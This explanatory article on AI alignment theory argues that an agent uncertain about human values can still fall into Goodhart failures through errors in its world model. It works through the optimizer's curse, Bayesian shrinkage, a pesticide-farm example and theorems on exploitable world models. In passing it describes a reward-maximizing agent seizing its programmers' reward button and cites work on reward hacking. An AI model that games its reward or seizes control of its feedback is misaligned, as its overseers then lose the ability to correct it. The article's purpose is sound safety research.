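# Goodhart failures caused by errors in an agent's world model, and why uncertainty over values does not prevent them

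## What is the argument that uncertainty over values prevents Goodhart failures?

A Goodhart failure is a bad result that arises because optimization selects options whose value has been overestimated. An agent (a person, organization or machine that acts in pursuit of a goal) can overestimate an option because it is wrong about what is good or about what will happen. Researchers who work on giving goals to artificial agents have mostly worried about the first kind of error, and some propose to remedy it by leaving the agent unsure what people value. The agent then gives a probability to each of many accounts of what is good and picks the plan that does best on average.

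Goodhart failures are named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe four mechanisms behind it in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. In the regressional case, the proxy is only loosely correlated with the goal, so a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will find them worse than their height suggested (a form of the optimizer's curse). In the extremal case, hard optimization reaches unusual options where the correlation no longer holds. An example of the causal case is someone who notices that umbrellas and rain go together and carries an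 umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial case, other agents manipulate the proxy.

Value uncertainty most directly addresses a proxy that leaves out some of what matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model in which the features of the world compete for limited resources. In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the agent can lower it, use the freed resources for a feature that the proxy counts, and score higher. In one example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. If the world starts with 3 of each, maximizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the sum falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, the end point is the same, but the sum rises slightly from 4. Maximizing a proxy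 can therefore leave people much worse off than they could have been and still be better than doing nothing.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a harsher result, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true objective. Under suitable conditions, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the status quo with the same proxy. Both results concern an agent that treats one fixed proxy as the true objective, so the natural response is to build an agent that is uncertain about what the true objective is.

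### Expected utility and world models

Here, an outcome is a complete description of what happens in the world after an action, including what the agent never observes. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. An agent seldom knows which outcome its action will cause, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results.

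The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a choice between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. A walker rates being dry and unencumbered at 10, being dry but encumbered at 6, and getting wet at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and taking it has 6, so the walker should leave it. If the chance of rain is 50 percent, leaving it has an expected utility of 5, so the walker should take it. The better choice changes with the forecast even though the walker's tastes stay the same.

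The forecast is part of the agent's world model, which consists of its probabilities for outcomes and observations given its actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, likewise describes an agent by a predictive distribution over possible histories and a utility function on them. It cautions that this description is an idealization, since no real agent can compute exact probabilities and expectations over an exponentially large set of histories.

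Value uncertainty is a probability distribution over which utility function is the right one. The distribution an agent holds before it sees evidence is the prior, and the one it holds afterwards is the posterior. Under Bayes' law, each hypothesis about what people want gains or loses probability according to how strongly it predicted what the agent observed.

### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put these pieces together. Dewey's target was reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by numerical rewards. Such an agent aims at reward, and reward is not what people want from it. Dewey proposed "value learners" instead: agents that learn an initially unknown utility function and maximize it, provided that their designers can specify what counts as evidence about it. In its simplest form, a value learner chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

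$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U)\, U(o).$$

The first factor, $P(o \mid a)$, is the prediction of how probable the outcome $o$ is if the agent takes action $a$. The inner sum is the valuation. It takes the outcome as given and averages the utilities that the candidate utility functions $U$ assign to it, weighted by the probability of each candidate.

Dewey's own version weights each utility function by the probability it will have given everything the agent observes along the way, $P(U \mid o)$, rather than by its prior probability, $P(U)$. *Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on the paper, shows why this matters with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. Say the two are equally likely, a correct delivery has a utility of 1, and checking where the customer is reduces utility by 0.1. Flying straight to either place has an expected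 utility of 0.5. If the drone evaluated the plan "check, then deliver" with its present fifty-fifty weights, the delivery would still seem to be worth 0.5, and checking would only subtract 0.1. The plan is worth 0.9 under the weights the drone will have after checking, so a value learner has a reason to find out what people want before it acts.

An agent that is uncertain about values also has less reason to cheat. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a reward button whenever they like what an agent does. An agent that maximizes reward will do best by seizing the button. An agent that uses its estimated utility functions to rate the predicted outcomes of its plans should give that plan a low rating.

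### Armstrong's example

Stuart Armstrong's post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) uses a worked example to argue that averaging over utility functions stops the agent from sacrificing whatever it is unsure about. Armstrong starts from the problem described in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, which is that even when the errors in a learned utility function average to zero, a powerful optimizer will tend to choose outcomes that the function rates too highly. Many responses abandon expected utility altogether, but Armstrong argues that it works well enough as long as the designers include everything they know, and everything they know they don't know, in the calculation.

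There are 1,005 variables that people might care about, all starting at zero. The agent knows that people care about 5 specific variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing $x$ in a variable sets it to $\sqrt{x}$, so returns diminish.

In the proxy failure from Neth's model, an agent whose utility function is the mean of the 5 known variables invests 200 in each. Those variables rise to about 14.1 and the other 100 stay at zero. The agent's score is therefore about 14.1, while the mean of all 105 variables that people care about is 0.67.

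Now suppose the agent maximizes the expected mean of all 105 variables. Each possible set of 100 unidentified variables corresponds to one utility function, so there are more than $10^{139}$ of them, all equally probable. Any given unidentified variable has a one-in-ten chance of being in the set, so averaging over the utility functions gives each known variable a weight of 1 and each unidentified one a weight of 0.1. With square-root returns, the best plan sets each variable in proportion to its weight, with the known variables at $k$ and the others at $k/10$. The cost is $5k^2 + 1000(k/10)^2 = 15k^2$, which exhausts the budget at $k \approx 8.2$. Two thirds of the budget now goes to variables that the first agent ignored.

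Armstrong then changes the utility functions to use the minimum of the 105 variables instead of their mean. This reflects the idea that people's values may be fragile, so that losing one important thing ruins the whole. The agent now spreads its budget evenly and brings every variable to about 1.0, because skipping a single unidentified variable would save less than a thousandth of the budget and carry a 10 percent risk of reducing the minimum to zero.

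| What the agent maximizes | Each known variable | Each unidentified variable | Mean of the 105 that matter | Minimum of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second and third plans look fairly similar here. They come apart when some of the unidentified variables are "stiff", meaning that they take far more investment to reach the same level. An agent that maximizes the expected mean then leaves the stiff variables barely above zero, although some of them probably matter. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum gambles on ignoring them only while they are few. By the time there are 40, it is almost certain that people care about at least one, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables together. (Armstrong puts the extra cost of a stiff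 variable at 40 times. The behaviour he reports fits a cost of 1,600 times, which is what results if the same investment has a fortieth of the effect. At 40 times, equal treatment is already the best plan with a single stiff variable.)

So uncertainty alone does not produce the caution. Suppose returns were linear, with each unit of budget raising a variable by one unit. A unit spent on a known variable would then add 1 to the sum for certain, and a unit spent on an unidentified variable would add 0.1 in expectation. An agent maximizing the expected mean would put its whole budget into the 5 known variables, as the crude proxy did, and it would be right to do so given those utility functions. Diminishing returns, together with the designers' knowledge that value is fragile, protect the unidentified variables. Armstrong accepts that the designers have to put this fragility into the utility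 functions by hand. A softened version of the strict minimum would also work, and the agent does not need to know exactly how many variables matter.

### The guarantee

The example illustrates a general result. If the agent's probabilities for both outcomes and utility functions are correct, no other choice has higher expected utility than the one the formula selects. This is because the formula then gives the true expected utility of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Demski and Garrabrant say much the same of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments. If the environment really comes from AIXI's prior, AIXI gets the maximum expected reward, but this is "essentially the definition of AIXI".

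The result rules out the systematic disappointment that Goodhart's law would lead us to expect. The 2023 *AISC team report*, from the AI Safety Camp research programme, compares two ways of estimating an action's value. A proxy can be right on average for each action and still be too high for the action that maximizes it, because selection favours overestimates. An expectation computed from correct probabilities already accounts for those errors, so it remains right on average even for the chosen action. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which true values cluster around zero with a variance of 1, and each measurement is off by 10, up or down with equal odds. A naive agent that reads 10.5 expects a true value of 10.5. An agent with correct probabilities reasons that the true value is either 0.5 or 20.5, that 20.5 is next to impossible, and expects 0.5.

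The guarantee applies only to the average, so a plan that was the best available bet can still turn out badly. It also doesn't determine which utility functions belong in the average. Each of the second and third plans in the table is optimal for the utility functions it was based on, but worse than the other plan for the utility functions that plan was based on.

The argument depends on what it means for the agent's distribution to be "correct". In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski doubts that mixing many flawed utility functions yields a safe one, but accepts that the argument works if the true utility function really is drawn from the agent's distribution, or if the distribution precisely captures the designers' own uncertainty. Few people would claim that a prior someone has actually written down meets either condition. They usually fall back on a weaker assumption called realizability,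 which is that the agent gives the true hypothesis some probability. Realizability is not enough for the guarantee as stated, since the true hypothesis may have far too little weight, but without it the agent has no correct hypothesis for the evidence to favour.

In Armstrong's example, realizability holds by construction, because the right set of 100 variables is among the $10^{139}$ sets the agent considers. If people also cared about a variable missing from the list, none of the three agents would spend anything on it. Armstrong raises this problem himself, asking where the list would come from and what to do about a variable that people might want either high or low.

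Those are questions about values, but the guarantee also requires the outcome probabilities $P(o \mid a)$ to be correct, and averaging over utility functions does not change them, however broad the value uncertainty. If $\bar{U}(o)$ is the inner sum in Dewey's formula, the agent maximizes $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,\bar{U}(o)$, just as an agent with no doubts about values would if its utility function were $\bar{U}$. Letting evidence change the weights makes no difference here because, as *Value learners & wireheading* points out, a rule for revising utility functions in light of the agent's history yields a single utility function over histories.

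Armstrong's example cannot show this, because its agent knows exactly what each investment does. For every plan, $P(o \mid a)$ is 1 for the outcome that actually follows and 0 for all others. A comment under the post does mention actions with perverse effects on the variables they were meant to raise.

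## How can a plan fail when the agent's uncertainty over values is right?

An agent that is wrong about what its actions will do can choose a disastrous plan even if its beliefs about values are faultless.

For example, an agent that runs a farm might have to choose between two plans. Plan *a* is to spray a familiar pesticide, which is certain to produce an ordinary harvest ($o_1$). Plan *b* is to spray a new one, which leads either to a bigger harvest ($o_2$) or to poisoned groundwater ($o_3$). The agent is unsure which of two utility functions is right, and its probabilities for them are correct. But its world model assigns a probability of 0.01 to poisoned groundwater under plan *b*, when the real probability is 0.30.

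| | $o_1$ (plan *a*) | $o_2$ | $o_3$ | Plan *b* in the model | Plan *b* in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | 6 | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −23 |
| $U_2$ | 5 | 8 | −80 | 7.12 | −18.4 |

Under $U_1$, the agent calculates that plan *b* is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, but it is really worth 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 100 = −23. This is model exploitation, a Goodhart failure in which an error in the world model makes the worse plan look better.

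Changing the probabilities of the two utility functions does not help. If $U_1$ has probability $w$, plan *b* leads plan *a* by 2.12 + 0.78$w$ in the model, which is positive for every $w$ from 0 to 1. In reality, plan *b* trails by at least 23.4. The choice depends almost entirely on the model's probability of poisoned groundwater. Plan *b* stops looking better under $U_1$ once that probability exceeds 3.6 percent, and under $U_2$ once it exceeds 3.4 percent. The value of $w$ affects the choice only between those two figures.

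### When every utility function agrees

The same holds for any number of utility functions. If plan *b*'s predicted result scores higher than plan *a*'s on every utility function with nonzero weight, it also scores higher on every weighted average of them. Evidence about what people want can only move weight between these functions, so it cannot reverse the ranking.

It also means the agent has no reason to ask the farmer about values. The sandwich drone checked where its customer was because the answer could change the delivery. Here, no answer would change the plan, so a value learner would consider any effort spent asking wasted.

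Such agreement is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe a related case, which they call "spurious unanimity", in which two men both want to fight a duel. Their tastes are opposed, since each wants to be the one who wins, but each believes he has at least an 85 percent chance of winning. Gilboa and his coauthors doubt that this agreement gives society a good reason to prefer the duel. The duellists agree because they hold contradictory beliefs, whereas $U_1$ and $U_2$ agree because the agent evaluates both with the same forecast, so adding more utility functions that favour plan *b* would provide no evidence about groundwater.

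### The optimizer's curse

With only two plans to compare, an error this large in the more attractive one might be bad luck. When an agent compares many plans, such errors become likely in the plan it chooses, because overestimating a plan makes the agent more likely to choose it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which arises even if the errors in each plan's estimate average to zero.

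Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for plan $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $j$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than $j$, and the right-hand one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than $i^*$. Plan $j$ is the best whatever the estimates are, so its error $V_j - \mu_j$ averages zero. The chosen plan's error must therefore average zero or more.

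Suppose that all the plans have the same true value and that the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The winner's expected error is 0.85 with three plans and 1.54 with ten. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for 1,000 plans and 4.87 for a million. This growth is slow, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the expected error of the best of $n$ plans can never exceed $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations. But the expected error is proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation raises it more than going from a thousand plans to a million.

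The expected error is largest when the plans have equal value. If three plans have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected error falls to 0.54, and the agent picks the best plan 73 percent of the time. The original paper gave an expected error of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced to a mistake in their simulation. With values of −3, 0 and 3, the expected error is 0.07.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes a naive estimate of the chosen plan's value too optimistic. This does not by itself mean that the agent chooses badly. If all estimates are equally reliable and the agent knows nothing else that distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

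The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine can be off by up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. An agent choosing among plans has the same problem if its world model is reliable about familiar plans and unreliable about strange ones, because the strange ones will be over-represented among the plans that look best.

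### What averaging over utility functions removes

Suppose an agent averages the estimates from $K$ utility functions. Its estimate for each plan contains two kinds of error. One comes from mispredicting what the plan will lead to, and all the utility functions share it. The other comes from misjudging how good the predicted result is, and in the most favourable case it is independent for each utility function. If the two kinds have variances $s_{\text{pred}}^2$ and $s_{\text{val}}^2$, the variance of the total error is

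$$s_{\text{pred}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{val}}^2}{K}.$$

Increasing $K$ shrinks the valuation term towards zero but does not change the prediction term. The table shows the winner's expected error when both variances are 1 and all the plans are equally good.

| Utility functions averaged | 10 plans | 1,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
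| No limit | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

If predictions were perfect, averaging 100 utility functions would cut the error for a million plans to about 0.5. With prediction errors, it stays near 4.9, and nearly all of the possible improvement comes from the first ten utility functions.

The formula overstates how much averaging will usually help, because it assumes that valuation errors are independent. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski expects plausible utility functions to agree a good deal, since they are all attempts to generalize from the same data. If so, they are likely to share mistakes too, and averaging cannot remove shared mistakes.

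The formula also assumes that a misprediction shifts every utility function's estimate by the same amount. If the mispredicted outcome were good under some utility functions and bad under others, some of the error would cancel in the average. In the farm example, poisoned groundwater is very bad under both. The agent overestimates plan *b* by 31.9 under $U_1$ and by 25.5 under $U_2$, so every weighted average of the two is too high by between 25.5 and 31.9.

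Some prediction errors don't affect which plan the agent chooses. Smith and Winkler point out that different plans for developing an oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is too high, all the plans look better than they are, but their ranking may not change. The dangerous prediction errors are those that differ between plans but stay the same whichever utility function the agent uses.

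### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence about a plan's value. The decision maker starts with a prior distribution over the true values, states how accurate the estimates are, applies Bayes' law and ranks the plans by their posterior means. If the true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate $V$ has a normal error with variance $s^2$, the posterior mean is

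$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(V - m).$$

The less reliable the estimate, the more this formula pulls it back towards $m$. Someone who knew how noisy each box's label was would discount the 60 heavily and take the box marked 50. If the prior and the error variances are correct, the optimizer's curse disappears.

Statisticians use methods of this kind for real decisions. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested one in simulations and at Meta, and report that it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. This is good evidence that shrinkage can work despite some error in its assumptions, but weaker evidence about an agent that searches an enormous space of plans, where a few badly wrong assumptions may determine which plan it chooses.

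Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in the Arbital article on "Goodhart's Curse", Yudkowsky's name for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Yudkowsky argues that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the variance. If either contains a large flaw, a wide enough search is likely to select plans that score higher because of the flaw.

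Suppose the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the agent believes that every estimate has an error variance of 1. It therefore halves every estimate. The agent is right about the error variance for 999 plans in every 1,000, but the error variance for the remaining plan is 100.

An agent that considers ten plans will usually have no badly estimated plan among them. Halving the estimates works as intended, and the plan it picks is worth about 1.1 on average. An agent that considers a million plans will have about a thousand badly estimated ones, and the highest estimate among those will be around 33. After halving, that plan still appears to be worth 16, but its true value averages only 0.3. The highest estimate among the other plans is 6.9, which halves to 3.4, and that plan is worth 3.4 on average. The agent picks the badly estimated plan instead, so it does worse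 on average than the agent that considered ten.

### Four ways for the forecast to be wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, which Garrabrant first distinguished. It describes each as a way for a proxy to diverge from a goal. When an agent has the right beliefs about values but a wrong world model, the proxy is a plan's expected utility in the model, and the goal is the plan's expected utility in reality. Any of the four mechanisms could explain why the agent on the farm puts the risk at 1 percent.

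The agent may have selected a lucky result. If the real risk is 30 percent per plot, ten independent trial plots will all stay clean about 3 percent of the time. An agent that tests a hundred equally dangerous pesticides this way should therefore expect about three to stay clean in all ten plots. This is a regressional failure, a category that includes the optimizer's curse.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of extremal failure, in which a relationship breaks down under unusual conditions. In the first, the agent's model is too simple. It may leave out terms that are negligible at low doses of pesticide but important at high ones. In the second, the relationship itself changes. For example, soil that absorbs a small dose might let a large one run through. Their own example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

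A causal failure could arise if the records came from farmers with clay soil, which protected their groundwater. The pesticide would then be correlated with clean water in the data, but spraying the pesticide on sandy soil would not keep the water clean. An agent's own actions can also break a relationship that it has understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.

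The failure would be adversarial if the manufacturer knew that the agent buys whatever has the cleanest trial record, and hid the trials that went badly.

(Some readers find the categories too broad. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional type does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about.)

Shrinkage mainly addresses the regressional type. Demski once argued that Bayesian reasoning eliminates regressional failures, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Demski argues that the agent needs to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could systematically improve its estimates by adjusting them up or down according to their size. Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibration when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Even a calibrated learner may be wrong about extreme cases, because it has seen few of them. The agent did not misunderstand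 what people value in any of the four explanations for the farm's bad forecast, so uncertainty over values would not correct the error in any of them.

### Protection by luck

Value uncertainty can still prevent the failure if one of the agent's candidate utility functions happens to penalize the dangerous plan. Suppose that $U_1$ is the right utility function, and that the agent divides its probability between $U_1$ and a third function, $U_3$, which differs only in rating poisoned groundwater at −1,000. Under $U_3$, plan *b* has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 in the agent's model. The agent then chooses plan *a* if it gives $U_3$ a probability above about 32 percent.

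The more severe the protective function's penalty, the less probability it needs. Demski's first rough analysis was that even the true utility function needs more than half of the total weight to be guaranteed any consideration, since a plan might satisfy all the other functions and sacrifice the true one completely. Armstrong replied that this holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources, and that a function with steep losses has more influence. The farm example supports Armstrong, because a probability of 3 percent would be enough if $U_3$ rated poisoned groundwater at −10,000.

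The agent avoids plan *b* here because an exaggerated penalty makes up for an underestimated risk. But exaggerated penalties may not fall on the outcomes whose probability the model gets wrong. They can also make the agent reject a better plan when the model is right. If another new pesticide really carried a 1 percent risk, the agent would reject it too, even though it would be worth 8.9 under $U_1$ and plan *a* only 6. If the model assigned poisoned groundwater a probability of zero, no finite penalty would have any effect.

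A utility function can also protect the agent for an unrelated reason. For example, one that penalizes synthetic chemicals as such would give even the bigger harvest a low score, which might lead the agent to reject plan *b*. It would not protect the agent from an organic pesticide with the same hidden danger.

This protection can disappear as the agent learns what people want. Good evidence about values will favour $U_1$ over $U_3$, and when the probability of $U_3$ drops below 32 percent, the agent will switch to plan *b*. Its expected utility under $U_1$ then falls from 6 to −23, even though its beliefs about values have improved. Yudkowsky describes a similar danger when the formal definition of what an AI should value is faulty. Uncertainty may keep the AI from choosing a harmful option at first, but this protection ends once the AI has learned enough about people to resolve the uncertainty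 in the way the faulty definition implies.

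## Can an imperfect world model avoid being exploited?

The agent on the farm was wrong about one pesticide by 29 percentage points. A world model with smaller errors might be good enough if it ranked plans correctly. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) prove that when the agent can fine-tune its behaviour, an imperfect model almost always ranks some pair of plans in the wrong order. How much harm this can do depends on the size of the error and on how far ahead the agent plans.

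### Exploitable models

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and an agent that can see the current state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition model is the part of a world model that predicts consequences, by giving the probability of each next state for the current state and action. The agent receives a reward at every step, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ under a transition model $T$, written $J_T(\pi)$, is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

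Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

A pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is an inversion if the agent, using its model $T'$, expects switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ to improve things, but the switch makes things worse in reality, $T$.

A version of the farm that runs over many seasons shows what this involves. A healthy field earns 0.6 a season with the familiar pesticide and 1 with the new one. The new pesticide has a probability $p$ of making the field barren each season, and a barren field earns nothing from then on. If the agent uses the new pesticide in a fraction $\theta$ of seasons, chosen at random, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value of its policy is

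$$J(\theta) = \frac{0.6 + 0.4\,\theta}{0.1 + 0.9\,p\,\theta}.$$

Always using the familiar pesticide is worth 6. If the agent's model puts $p$ at 0.01, always using the new one seems to be worth 9.17. If $p$ is really 0.30, always using the new one is worth 2.70. The model and reality are therefore exploitable, and an agent that maximizes value in the model will choose the worst policy available.

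A wrong model is not always exploitable, though. In this example, using more of the new pesticide is better whenever $p$ is below about 7.4 percent. If the real risk is 5 percent, a model that puts it at 1 percent overstates the value of the new pesticide but still ranks every policy correctly.

### Why some pair of policies almost always comes out reversed

This way of avoiding exploitation stops working once the farm has one more option. Suppose a third pesticide is harmless and earns 0.62 a season, and the agent knows this. The agent still puts the new pesticide's risk at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent.

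| Policy | Value in the model | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Always the familiar pesticide | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| The new one in 10 percent of seasons, otherwise the familiar one | 6.34 | 6.12 |
| Always the third pesticide | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| Always the new pesticide | 9.17 | 6.90 |

The model correctly ranks the three policies that stick to one pesticide. But it ranks the mixed policy above the policy of using only the third pesticide, when the mixed policy is worse in reality.

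Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that exploitability is the normal case. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to its probabilities. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless at least one model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial model gives all policies the same value, and equivalent models rank all policies identically, including ties. So if neither the true model nor the agent's wrong model is trivial, the wrong model can avoid every inversion only by getting the entire ranking right.

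The proof starts from the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, as in the formula for $J(\theta)$. This holds in general because the state values solve a system of linear equations, with one equation per state. Such functions are smooth, so each has a gradient at every policy, the direction of adjustment that raises the value fastest.

If the gradients under the two models point in different directions at some policy, there is an adjustment that raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. A small step forwards along that direction and a small step backwards give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. (The only exception is where one of the gradients is zero.)

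Alternatively, the gradients could point the same way throughout the open set. A relation between ratios of polynomials that holds on a small region extends to the whole space of policies, so the gradients would then point the same way everywhere. Policies that are equally good under one model would be equally good under the other, and any change of policy that raises the value under one would raise it under the other. The two models must therefore be equivalent, which is one of the exceptions.

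The theorem holds for any reward function. An agent that is uncertain over values and puts fixed weights on several reward functions maximizes their weighted average, which is itself a reward function, so the theorem still applies.

### Near-optimal policies and finite sets

Inversions can occur even among the near-optimal policies that a competent agent would consider. Value changes smoothly with the policy, so the policies within any given margin of the best one include a neighbourhood of small adjustments to it. That neighbourhood contains an open set, so the theorem applies there too. It also applies to policies that almost always take the same action in each state.

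The farm has an inversion of this kind close to its best policy. In the model, using the familiar pesticide in 5 percent of seasons and the new one otherwise is worth 9.03, while using the third pesticide in 6 percent of seasons and the new one otherwise is worth 9.01. Their real values are 6.865 and 6.867, so the order reverses, but choosing the wrong one would lose the agent only 0.002. If the agent maximized value in the model, it would always use the new pesticide, which is also the best policy in reality. The theorem guarantees that an inversion exists, but not that it is large or that an optimizer will choose the worse of the two policies.

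Limiting the agent to a short list of policies is another possible escape. For errors in values, there is a reassuring result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders while the transition model stays the same. They proved the corresponding impossibility theorem for policy sets that contain an open set. But they also proved that, on a finite set of policies, every reward function has a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this needs one more condition, which excludes a few degenerate cases.)

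Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks a combination above one the owner prefers. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

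The argument for finite sets of policies gradually changes a reward function into its opposite. Before the ranking of any two policies reverses, the two must tie, and the reward function at the first tie is a safe proxy. This works because value is linear in the rewards. The argument does not carry over to transition models, because value is not linear in the transition probabilities and a transition model has no opposite, since probabilities cannot be negative.

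Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a case with three policies in which no safe, non-equivalent transition model exists. Under any transition model, one policy always earns the reward, one never does, and the third sometimes does, so all transition models rank the policies the same way. The guarantee for rewards therefore does not carry over to transition models, but the failure is harmless in this case because no error about transitions could mislead the agent. It is an open question whether some other condition would guarantee safety on finite sets of policies. A finite set does help in the farm example, because an agent that must choose one pesticide and keep to it would rank all three correctly.

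### The safe horizon

Since small inversions matter little, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when a model can avoid large ones. They call two transition models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ under both. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, taking the state and action for which they differ most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

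$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the most the agent can earn in a single step, this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101.

| Largest error $\delta$ | Horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ | Horizon for $\varepsilon = 10$ |
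|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |
| 0.000001 | 317 | 1,001 | 3,168 |

Planning about ten times further ahead with the same tolerance takes a model that is a hundred times more accurate.

The formula rests on a bound from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, on how far a policy's value in the model can be from its real value. Older versions of the bound let errors pile up as if the model could go wrong by another $\delta$ at every step without limit. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the predicted and the real distribution over states instead. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, which gives a maximum error of

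$$B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

An inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ requires the model's errors on the two policies to total more than $2\varepsilon$. This cannot happen if $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for the horizon gives the formula.

No better guarantee is possible from $\delta$ alone. Suppose two pesticides each earn 1 a season, but one is harmless and the other has a 1 percent chance of making the field barren. If the agent mistakes each for the other, $\delta$ is 0.01. At a horizon of 11, it values the dangerous one at 11 and the harmless one at 10. The real values are the reverse, so the inversion is exactly 1.

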